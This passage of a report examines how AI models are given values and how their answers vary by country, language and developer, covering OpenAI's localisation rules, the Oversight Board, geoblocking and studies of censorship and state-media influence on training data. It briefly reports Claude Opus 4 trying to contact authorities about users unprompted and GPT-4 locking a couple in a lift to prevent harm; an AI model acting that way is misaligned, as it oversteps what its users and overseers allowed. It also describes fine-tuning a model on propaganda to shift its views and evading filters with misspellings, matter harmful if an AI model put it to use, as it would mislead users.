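| Conflicting principles | No ranking | Generally safety first, then ethics, company guidelines and helpfulness | Higher-ranked instructions win; if two top-level rules conflict, do nothing (2025 text) |

Most of the red lines cover acts that hardly any government defends, but mass surveillance is an exception. OpenAI forbids using its models for it, although many countries' laws let security agencies collect data in bulk. The company therefore added its own judgment, and a developer who included only what legal systems agree on would probably have left that ban out.

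OpenAI's rule for conflicts is clear, but doing nothing can cause harm. A model can decline to help with suspicious code without doing much harm. But if a woman asks whether a man who threatened her has left prison, a model that stays silent because privacy and safety conflict could put her in danger.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and thinks the October rewrite may have widened the gap. OpenAI prefers rules because it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what was good for society. That is a fair worry, though OpenAI already settles some moral questions when it chooses the red lines.

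OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and it includes worked examples to show how the principles apply. In a court, two sides would argue such a case before an independent judge, but OpenAI writes both the principles and the examples. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company has asked the public where it disagrees with the balance in the new version.

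### A hundred mistakes, judged twice

In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, three Google researchers, Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026), tested whether the Universal Declaration could guide AI agents during training. They used 100 simulated cases in which an agent had failed at a task, and had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, assess the failures and suggest improvements. The models did this under two frameworks. One was based on the Declaration and other human-rights principles. The other, AIR 2024, combines safety rules from eight government policies and 16 corporate guidelines.

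In one case, a user asks an agent to check whether anyone has already described a new kind of surgical suture. The agent misses a description in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that the user can patent the design. Under AIR 2024, the feedback treated this as risky advice in a regulated industry and recommended adding disclaimers and consulting a patent lawyer. Under the human-rights framework, the feedback warned that a restrictive patent could keep an affordable device from patients. It recommended consulting medical experts and considering licences that would make the suture available in poor countries.

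The second set of comments takes account of people outside the conversation, which the researchers see as the main advantage of using human rights. But neither set would have helped the agent find the Japanese manual. Two articles of the Declaration also conflict in this case. Article 25 includes medical care in the right to an adequate standard of living, while Article 27 protects people's material interests in their scientific work. An inventor who asked only for a search might reasonably object to an agent that favoured Article 25 over Article 27.

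The researchers also built two ideas from human-rights law into the instructions. The models had to consider whether the people affected were especially vulnerable, and whether anyone could reverse the harm, as a company can by refunding an unfair charge. These ideas may be more useful to a developer than the list of rights, because they help a model judge how careful to be. For example, a model might hesitate to reveal an old conviction to the woman's neighbours, who couldn't then forget it.

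Vazquez Llorente and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They compared feedback but didn't train an agent on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would make an agent behave better. The comments differed, as we would expect from two different frameworks. The researchers also leave conflicts between rights for future work. They want rules that would stop an agent from balancing rights by itself and refer it to court decisions or "culturally-sensitive frameworks" instead. The agent's answers will differ by country if those frameworks do.

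### When models accept limits on rights

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing models on such conflicts, using scenarios in which a government restricts a right for the sake of something else, such as public safety. The 144 scenarios covered 24 articles of the Declaration, each with a mild and a severe restriction in normal times, civil unrest and a natural disaster. With versions in eight languages, there were 1,152. GPT-4.1 graded the models' written answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

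Models answered the same scenarios differently in different languages. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Most models accepted restrictions significantly more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Models could also disagree widely within one language. In Zulu, the averages ranged from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5, a model from China, although the Zulu translations were less reliable than the others.

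Accepting a restriction isn't necessarily a mistake, because Article 29 of the Declaration allows limits that protect other people's rights, public order or the general welfare. The models accepted restrictions more readily in natural disasters than in civil unrest, and many lawyers would also find a curfew easier to justify after an earthquake than during protests. The models were also more willing to limit economic and social rights than political and civil ones, which has some basis in law because the main treaty on economic and social rights lets governments fulfil them gradually, as resources allow. But no legal principle makes a curfew more acceptable when it is described in Hindi.

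A single instruction could also shift the models' answers substantially. When Samway and colleagues told the models to act as staunch defenders of individual rights or of government authority, the answers moved in that direction. A business or ministry that builds a service on one of these models could give it a similar instruction. So a developer that trained human rights into a model would still have to decide how far customers could override them.

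The results also depended on how the models were asked to answer. None differed significantly from human raters when choosing a number from 1 to 5, but nine of the 11 did when writing a paragraph, mostly by accepting restrictions more often than people had. That comparison used only four raters and 20 scenarios, so it is weak evidence about what people in general think. The grading was also rough: two people who checked a sample of 100 answers gave the same grade 56% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a gap like GPT-3.5's is harder to dismiss. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones may be more consistent.

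### A board that applies human-rights law

Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal depends on a tribunal that can apply human rights to a private company's decisions. The closest precedent is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board published its first rulings in January 2021. Its members come from many countries and include legal scholars, journalists and former politicians. They check each decision against Meta's own rules and values, then usually apply the three-part test from international law. Meta has to carry out their ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law.

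David Kaye, an American law professor, had argued for using human-rights law in this way in a 2018 report he wrote as the UN's expert on freedom of expression. He criticised companies for relying on their own discretionary standards. Following national law wouldn't be enough, because some national laws require censorship. Human-rights law would give users in every country a standard they could recognise and require companies to explain their decisions. It would also help companies resist governments. If Thailand orders Facebook to delete criticism of the king, the company can reply that Thailand has accepted Article 19, which is a better answer than citing its terms of service.

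The legal scholar Evelyn Douek was more doubtful in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), where she argued that the law is too indeterminate to settle many hard cases. People can use a word like "necessary" to defend opposite results, and courts worked out its meaning in disputes with governments, whose responsibilities differ from a company's. A platform could therefore choose the outcome it preferred and claim that human rights required it. Douek still saw some value in giving companies and their critics a common language for these arguments.

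A Dutch holiday video supports both of them. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the Netherlands posted a clip of a child meeting St Nicholas and two people dressed as his helper Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, with their faces painted black. Facebook had banned blackface worldwide that August, so it removed the clip. Dutch law allowed the costume, and many Dutch people considered it harmless. But in 2015 a UN committee on racial discrimination had urged the Netherlands to remove the character's racist features.

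The Board upheld the removal in April 2021. Most members thought that letting such images build up on Facebook would contribute to discrimination against Black people, and that removing them was proportionate. A minority applied the same test and found too little evidence linking this family's video to that harm.

Kaye could point out that the user received public reasons, including an account of the Dutch debate and the minority's objections, which Facebook's original notice had lacked. Douek could reply that the members used the same law and still disagreed, because it didn't specify how much evidence of harm they needed. A model trained on this case would have a similar problem. If developers recorded only the verdict, the training data would omit the disagreement, but if they recorded both opinions, the model would still need a way to choose between them when someone asks it to design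 a Zwarte Piet costume.

The Board also took months to rule on one short video, while a chatbot has to answer in seconds. Its power over Meta's general rules is only advisory. In January 2025, Meta loosened its hateful speech rules, and a few months later the Board complained that the company had acted hastily and published no information about any prior review of the effects on human rights. A value target consists of general rules, so a similar board for an AI company would need more power over such rules than this one has.

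### One rule, several readings

An AI company can't convene a board for every message, so it relies on models to interpret its rules. He and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under these laws during a lockdown for a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out, reasoning that confining them longer might do more harm than good.

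The law forbade harm both times, but the model had to decide what counted as harm and how to compare harms. Company rules can have the same ambiguity. An instruction to "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or also damage to someone's reputation. For the woman with the old conviction, the narrow reading favours answering the user's question, while the broad one favours protecting her.

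One of Anthropic's early principles was to prefer whatever was "less risky for humanity in the long run". A model could take that as permission to override an individual user for the greater good. In tests reported in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities about users who seemed to be doing something seriously immoral, though Anthropic hadn't explicitly told it to. One group of researchers suggests that vague principles might contribute to such behaviour, but accepts that a causal link is hard to establish.

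Asking the public to write the rules doesn't remove the ambiguity. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help draft a constitution, who submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations. Another was that nobody should train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A developer who adopted both would have to work out whether and where they conflict.

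Legal systems have ways to limit this kind of disagreement. Regulators can turn a vague statute into detailed rules, higher courts can correct lower ones, and precedent narrows how later judges can interpret the law. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. He and colleagues found few comparable safeguards in how developers train models on written principles.

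They therefore borrowed two of these methods. The first was to revise ambiguous rules so that a panel of models disagreed less about whether an answer complied. The second was to give the models instructions for interpreting the rules, like the legal canons judges use. They tested both on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and each method made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent.

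Consistency would make a model's behaviour easier to predict, but it doesn't help a developer choose between readings of a rule. A developer could rewrite "respect privacy" to forbid revealing a private person's old conviction, and every model on the panel might then apply it in the same way. Users everywhere would get something close to the European answer. The panel might agree just as well on a rule that allowed a model to repeat anything in a public court record, which would give users everywhere the American answer.

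## How do companies fit one service to many legal systems?

Rules that every model interprets in the same way would still conflict with national laws that forbid what the rules allow. Internet platforms faced this problem long before AI companies did, and most settled on *geoblocking*, which means withholding content or a feature from users in particular places. They apply one set of rules everywhere, and when a country's law forbids something those rules permit, they hide it only in that country. A platform usually infers a user's location from their IP address, a number that identifies their internet connection.

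Suppose a Thai court orders Meta to delete a joke about the king from Facebook. If the joke doesn't break Meta's own rules, the company can hide it in Thailand and leave it up everywhere else. A post threatening to kill the king would break those rules, so Meta would delete it worldwide.

Governments often ask platforms to restrict content. X reported 72,703 legal requests to remove content in the first half of 2024 and acted on about 71% of them. It removed some of those posts worldwide, so only some of the requests it acted on led to geoblocking.

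### How far does a national order reach?

In April 2000 LICRA, a French anti-racism group, wrote to Yahoo in California about Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. The sales were illegal in France, and LICRA gave Yahoo eight days to stop them, "at least on the French Territory". LICRA sued after five days, according to the appeal ruling reproduced in Hall Approved's *Yahoo Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme Et L'Antisemitisme*.

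A Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users out of the auctions, and Yahoo objected that this was technically impossible. According to Past Paper Hero's *League Against Racism & Antisemitism v. YAHOO! Inc*, the court's experts estimated that IP addresses would correctly locate about 70% of users, and they suggested also asking users to declare their nationality. That November, the court upheld its order. Yahoo could be fined more than $13,000 a day, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Ninth Circuit Overrules Declaratory Judgment for Yahoo!* (2004).

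Yahoo asked American courts to declare the order unenforceable. In 2006, an appeals court ordered the case dismissed and the Supreme Court declined to review it, according to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc. v. UEJF and LICRA*. Out-Law News' *Yahoo!'s Nazi auctions appeal dismissed in US* pointed out that the judges never settled whether American free-speech rights protect a company from a foreign order. By then Yahoo had long since banned Nazi items from its auctions in every country. It denied that the French ruling was the reason, but the ban that followed a dispute about French users also applied to Americans.

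In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided whether the EU's right to have links removed from search results extends beyond Europe. France's data regulator, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for removing links from European versions of its search engine but not from google.com. The court sided with Google and kept the rule within Europe, partly because many countries don't recognise such a right and the balance between privacy and access to information is likely to vary around the world.

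Google still had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all member states and discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019). EU law therefore allows a geoblock that a determined user can evade. IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019) notes that a national authority may still order removal from every version where appropriate.

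Nine days after that ruling, the same court decided a case about a Facebook post. A user had shared an article about refugee benefits and added an insulting comment about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leader of Austria's Greens. Austrian courts found the comment defamatory. Facebook blocked it in Austria (Taylor Wessing, 2019), but Glawischnig-Piesczek wanted it removed everywhere.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) held that EU law doesn't stop a national court from ordering a platform to remove a post worldwide, as long as that court takes international law into account. The order can also cover "equivalent" posts, but only if the platform can find them without judging each one afresh. National courts therefore largely decide how far to go. An Australian judge showed more restraint in 2024, when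 he refused to extend a temporary order that would have made X hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide.

Removing "equivalent" content is much harder for a chatbot. Facebook can search for copies of a known comment, but a chatbot composes a new answer each time, so the company has nothing to search for in advance. One crude solution is to block a person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. The block also applied outside Australia and would have stopped an answer about any other Brian Hood.

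### Six places to change a model

A developer can change a model's behaviour for one country at any stage, from collecting the training data to deciding where to sell the product. The table compares six options. "Weights" are the learned numbers that determine a model's answers, and some developers let anyone download them.

| Where the change is made | Can users see it? | Can the company undo it? | How might users get round it? | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
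|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hardly ever | Only with more training | Paste in the missing material | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Rarely | Yes, if it kept the earlier version | Reword the request, or retrain the model | Yes |
| System prompt | Only if published or leaked | Within minutes | Reword the request | No |
| Output filter | Often, because the answer breaks off | Quickly | Use misspellings or code | No |
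| Disabled feature | Usually | Quickly | Disguise their location | Not if the company's servers control the feature |
| Withdrawal from the market | Yes | Quickly, once the dispute ends | Disguise their location, or find a copy | Only as a licence term |

To stop the model from joking about the king when a user asks, the developer could delete jokes about him from the training data, but the model would then also learn less about why people mock him. China's 2024 technical standard for AI services has a rule of this kind, under which developers should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Filtering training data mainly suits a company whose home market has strict rules, since training a separate model for every country costs too much.

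*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on examples of the answers the developer wants. Albergotti reported that OpenAI fine-tunes ChatGPT, for example to make better use of dialect samples the model has already seen. The same method could teach a model to refuse requests for jokes about the king, or to write him a compliment. People who download the model get the effects of this training too, but they can train it further themselves. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about Chinese politics the original avoided.

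A *system prompt* is text that a company puts before a conversation, such as "This user is in the kingdom, so do not joke about the monarch." Small changes to it can have large effects. In May 2025 an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, then began publishing Grok's prompts. Outsiders can check these for local instructions, but they see only the text that xAI chooses to publish.

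An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before or while the user sees it. ChatGPT's block on names worked like this. Filters are easy to add for one country, but they react to words and patterns, so one that catches jokes about the king may also catch a history essay that quotes them.

Companies can also switch off a whole feature. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025 without the image generation that it offered in the United States. A company can also leave a market entirely, as OpenAI did in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI returned after adding privacy notices and an age check. Withdrawal works poorly for models that people can download. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to its image-reading models from people who live in the EU, but they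 can still copy the files.

Fine-tuning is the most worrying of these methods if a government wants to shape opinion. A user who runs into a filter can tell that something is missing and look elsewhere, but a fine-tuned model can omit a king's critics from an answer that reads smoothly and seems complete. Fine-tuning may also carry one country's rules abroad, because a German company that downloads a model trained for the Chinese market gets those rules too.

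### OpenAI's rules for local versions

In May 2025, OpenAI offered governments a version of ChatGPT customised for each country's language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). It presented the project as a way to spread "democratic AI", and its listed principles included stopping governments from using AI to amass control. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* called how far the customisation would go one of the big open questions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said only that there would be no single approach for every country and that the company wanted to protect individual freedoms.

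OpenAI's policy of 6 February 2026 lets local versions of ChatGPT change their tone but not the balance of facts. When the law requires ChatGPT to omit information, every affected response must include a notice of the omission, without revealing what was left out. ChatGPT must also label any additions required by law. The policy says users should still have easy access to trustworthy information that matters for their safety.

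If a user in the kingdom asked about royal scandals, ChatGPT could describe those that are legal to discuss and say that it left out some allegations because of the law against insulting the crown. The user would then know to look elsewhere. This is much better than a silent omission, although the government still gets the information removed.

The policy doesn't cover cases where the notice itself is illegal. India's rules on blocking online content, for example, require strict confidentiality about government requests and the action taken on them. If a government applied similar secrecy to chatbots, OpenAI would have to break the law, break its promise or withdraw the service.

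There is also some tension between OpenAI's texts. In its February policy, the company promises that localization "will not override the binding rules". The policy does not repeat the 2025 Model Spec's exception for legal compliance, but it does describe legally required omissions. The most natural reading is that the exception still applies and now comes with a duty to disclose. In March 2026, OpenAI also highlighted its commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That commitment rules out one method of slanting answers, but the localization policy has to cover the rest, including fine-tuning.

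Unlike the red lines, the promises about facts and disclosure cover only OpenAI's consumer products. In the 2025 text, OpenAI encourages organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow these promises but doesn't require it. OpenAI says people can always use the consumer version instead, but that is less reassuring for a civil servant whose ministry allows only the official chatbot.

### A chatbot for the Emirates

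On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported in Semafor that the company was building a version of its service with G42 for the UAE government. It would use the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A source told him the UAE hoped its political line would match the monarchy's, but OpenAI may not have agreed to that.

Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, adjusted only where Emirati law prohibits content. They would see a notice when a restriction applied. Albergotti gave the example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might be told that the request was against the law. The user would know about the restriction but get no answer. Under the new policy, the company should remove only what the law requires.

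It is unclear whether a pro-monarchy chatbot would break OpenAI's rules. If it gave the same facts in a more deferential style, that could count as a change of tone. If it left out the imprisonment of government critics, it would change the balance of facts, but the rule against that may not apply to a version for government staff. It is also not obvious that flattering a ruler crosses any of OpenAI's red lines, which forbid uses such as persecution and manipulation.

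OpenAI also had a financial reason to accommodate the Emirates. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti wrote that the country's money might be crucial as OpenAI sought another $50 billion.

The partnership has since grown. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), Abu Dhabi's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 2 November 2026, and the two sides signed a series of agreements. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that they cover government services, energy, investment and education. In a related pilot, AI helps check food import applications, while officials make the final decision. A senior official said the partnership had begun early in the year,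 according to Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026).

Some customers can now run OpenAI's models on computers inside the UAE, which gives them more control over where their data goes. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* notes that the option supported only an older model, GPT-5.2, and lacked features such as image generation. Moving a model to Abu Dhabi doesn't change its answers, and checking food imports doesn't require a political position, so these projects don't show whether the UAE got the chatbot it reportedly wanted.

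### Estonia's school version

Estonia's version of ChatGPT teaches differently from the standard one. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the standard ChatGPT writes it, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study named after the national programme, reports that the app replies only in Estonian except in language lessons, and directs students who seem to be in trouble to Estonian support services.

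Educational psychologists in Estonia wrote 19 criteria for the app, such as whether it gets students to explain their reasoning. The team continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short. This is a good model for other local versions because people in the country can specify the behaviour they want and check whether they get it.

Estonia had to change its law in December 2025 before schools could use AI applications in formal teaching. Students got access in late January. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. In May, OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT Edu reached more than 20,000 Estonian students. That figure seems to measure access. Fintech Baltic (2026) reports that the education minister said that month that about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using the platform.

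The Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht reported in *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that the programme was expanding to vocational schools by September. Researchers from the University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI on a randomised trial of whether the app improves learning. Apolitical expected the trial's findings later in 2026.

Values became an issue even in this fairly harmless project. Ethicists at the University of Tartu identified 12 risks, which AI Leap summarises on its website. One is "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign provider conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that the app knows too little about Estonian culture and so threatens the language's future. But the ethicists also warned that an app built in Estonia might be less secure and of lower quality. Their main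 conclusion was that educational goals should guide the technology, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026).

A democracy that doesn't want to censor anyone can therefore have reasons to want a local variant. Estonia's worry about a foreign company's values resembles Gwagwa and Mollema's complaint on behalf of countries that buy their AI from abroad.

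### What other companies have published

No other leading American developer appears to have published a localisation policy as specific as OpenAI's.

Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. Businesses that build on Claude can't switch this off. The rule requires less than OpenAI's promise to give the reason for a legal omission, but unlike that promise, it covers products built by other companies. Anthropic also forbids customers from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. It has no published rule on how far Claude's own answers may change to suit a country's law. It restricts where it sells Claude, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies whose majority owners are based in places it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies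 operate.

Google has long hidden search results and YouTube videos in particular countries. Its guidelines for the Gemini app list harmful outputs to avoid, such as instructions for self-harm, but don't explain how answers should vary with national law. In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Gemini of breaking Indian law with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The next month Google announced limits on election questions in India. It applied similar limits in other countries holding elections, so, as with Yahoo's auctions, the restrictions also affected users far from the original dispute.

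Meta has a detailed procedure for posts that break local law but not its own rules. When a government reports one, the company reviews the request and may block the post in that country. It hasn't published an equivalent procedure for its AI assistant's answers. It has adjusted for Europe mainly by withholding features and limiting its licences.

SpaceX, which now owns Grok, has said the least about general principles. In January 2026, X announced that it would geoblock Grok's sexualised images of real people where they were illegal, but it didn't publish a list of those places. Indonesia and Malaysia had already temporarily blocked Grok.

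Grok is unusual because it also replies to people publicly on X, where its answers are ordinary posts that the platform can hide in one country. In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Courts usually don't know about insults in private chats, so they can't order them blocked in the same way. To keep such answers from Turkish users, the company would have to change the model, its instructions or its filters before anyone asked.

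## Which models have been shown to behave differently by country?

Suppose a Thai student in Melbourne asks a Chinese company's chatbot, in Thai, for a flyer to protest against the American president. Four countries are involved, and the answer could depend on any of them. A claim that models "behave differently by country" can therefore mean four things:

- **Location:** answers depend on where the user is (Australia).
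- **Language:** answers depend on the language of the request (Thai).
- **Developer:** models made in one country answer differently from models made elsewhere (China).
- **Subject:** answers depend on which country the request is about (the United States).

A local variant is supposed to respond to the user's location. The other three differences can appear even if a developer trains its model toward one set of values for the whole world, and they may be unplanned. If Australian law shapes the student's flyer, Australian voters can change that law, but they can't change a Chinese company's training methods or the way the web describes a foreign leader.

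### When the user crosses a border

The geoblock on Grok's sexualised images is the clearest case of a model behaving differently by location. On 14 January 2026, after people had used Grok to undress women in photographs, X announced that it was geoblocking the creation of new images of real people in underwear or bikinis. X also stopped Grok's account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. The same day, Elon Musk wrote that Grok's rules on nudity in pictures of imaginary adults would follow the standard of R-rated films in the United States and vary elsewhere with national law.

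Under these rules, two people could type the same request and get different results only because of where they were. Law best explains the limit on new images, although X acted only after two countries had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. The limit on editing was more of a company choice, since it also covered places where the edits were legal. X told users that some countries had stricter rules but gave no list, so people whose requests failed couldn't check whether the law was the reason.

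The Turkish court order of 9 July 2025 against Grok's insults to President Erdoğan is weaker evidence than it may seem. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, which clearly explains the order, but X could comply by hiding old posts without changing Grok's later answers. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked a later model, Grok 4 Fast, for flyers and poems criticising Turkish leaders. It never refused, so the order evidently hadn't made this model more cautious about Turkey everywhere. The requests came from Australia, so we don't know what a user in Istanbul would have got.

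Google and Meta have also varied their products by location. When Google added image generation to its chatbot in February 2024, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and said so on a help page. Google probably delayed the feature there out of legal caution, but the decision was still its own. In April 2024, as India's general election began, Meta's assistant answered some questions about Indian politicians with little more than a link to the Election Commission's website. Meta confirmed that it was restricting election-related keywords, and the reply mentioned the election, so users had some idea of the reason. This restriction also appears to have been the company's choice. The best-known report about ChatGPT describes plans for the UAE government's version, not actual answers.

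Researchers have tested the effect of a user's location much less than the effects of language, developer or subject. They usually reach models through an API, a connection meant for software, and send every request from one place. A better test would ask the same app the same question in the same language from two countries. Without such tests, we have to rely on announcements, press reports and court orders, which would miss any change a company kept quiet.

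### Whose tax law does a model assume?

A Mandarin speaker in Vancouver pays Canadian taxes, but a chatbot that sees only her question may answer with another country's rules. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested whether models treat language as a sign of which country's law applies. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and gave them in English and Chinese to four American and three Chinese models. They ran each prompt with no added instructions, with a request to be direct and concise, and with an order to give a single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and labelled each with the country whose rules it assumed.

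When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts assumed US rules, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. With no added instructions, the American models assumed US rules in only 29.2% of their answers to English prompts, and the rest mostly compared several countries or kept to general principles. They still assumed China's rules in 42.9% of their answers to Chinese prompts.

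Language mattered far more than where the developer was based. Across all the instructions, the American models assumed US rules in 42.9% of their English answers and 0.7% of their Chinese ones. The Chinese models assumed China's rules in 51.3% of their Chinese answers and 3.3% of their English ones. An English speaker who asks a Chinese model about income tax is therefore much more likely to get American rules than Chinese ones.

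Training data is the most plausible explanation, because so much English text about taxes and courts comes from the United States, though Wang and Suresh don't claim to have shown this. Feedback during training, differences in translation, or hidden instructions from the companies could also contribute. No company has a reason to give Canadians American tax advice, so the mistake looks accidental. A mention of the IRS may alert some users, but people new to a country are the least likely to recognise that it's the wrong agency.

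The study covers only two languages, and real users write more than the bare phrases it tested. One person labelled nearly all the answers, though a second coder agreed on 83.3% of a sample of 150. More importantly, Wang and Suresh measured which law a model assumes, not what it values. Describing China's rules on public assembly doesn't imply approval of them. The result still matters to any developer who wants a model to respect local law, because a model that inferred the jurisdiction from the language could apply Chinese speech law to the woman in Vancouver.

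### State media in the training data

The language of a prompt can also change how favourably a model describes a government. In *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English. They read both answers in one language, without knowing which prompt had produced which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance. When other models judged the answers, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% with Claude Sonnet to 88.2% with Claude Opus.

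Waight and colleagues trace this to propaganda. Chinese newspapers often print articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department, and other websites repeat the wording. The researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that matched these articles or ones from a party study app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is only 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who filtered out those sites would miss most of the material.

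The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted articles to see how such text affects a model. After just 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. In Chinese, the original model said that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it said that China was a democratic country.

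This experiment can't show that the same thing happened to Claude or ChatGPT, whose makers don't publish their training data. But when the researchers gave commercial models the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it between 3% and almost 10% of the time, so the phrase was probably in their training data. The pattern also extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's main language than in English where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if state media were shaping the training data.

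So training data best explains this difference, and the AI companies probably didn't intend it. The Chinese government meant to persuade its own citizens, and Waight and colleagues think the effect on chatbots has so far been unintentional. Nobody warned users, and the companies may not have known about the effect.

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete state-media phrases substantially more often. This shows that they remember more of the text, but not that their answers are more favourable to Beijing.

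Samway and colleagues' earlier finding is also a difference by language. Most models accepted limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Their test comes closer to measuring values than the test about tax and unemployment rules, because the models had to judge whether a restriction was acceptable.

### Models made in China

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

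The Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes by weaker models, but a false answer keeps information from a user just as a refusal does.

Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, to test whether the Chinese models differed because they were trained on more Chinese text, which already reflects decades of censorship. The models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just less capable or more cautious in general.

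Chinese law, which requires companies to restrict political content, is the best explanation for most of this difference. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect in August 2023, refused least often. But it also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't establish cause. They wrote their questions in June 2023, and only two of the nine models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, dated from 2025.

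Users could see that a model had refused, but usually not why. ChatGLM, for instance, replied with an apology that, as an AI assistant, it could only provide objective information. Ernie Bot's app sometimes suggested changing the topic and then erased the conversation.

A study of newer models, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found a less clear difference between Chinese and American developers. It compared how four Chinese and four American models handled political and nonpolitical harmful requests. Relative to the American models' refusal rate, the Chinese models' rate was 18.4 percentage points higher for political requests than for nonpolitical ones. But when the researchers reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in every possible way, 24% of the arrangements gave a result at least that large. The difference disappeared when they left out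 GPT-4o and Gemini.

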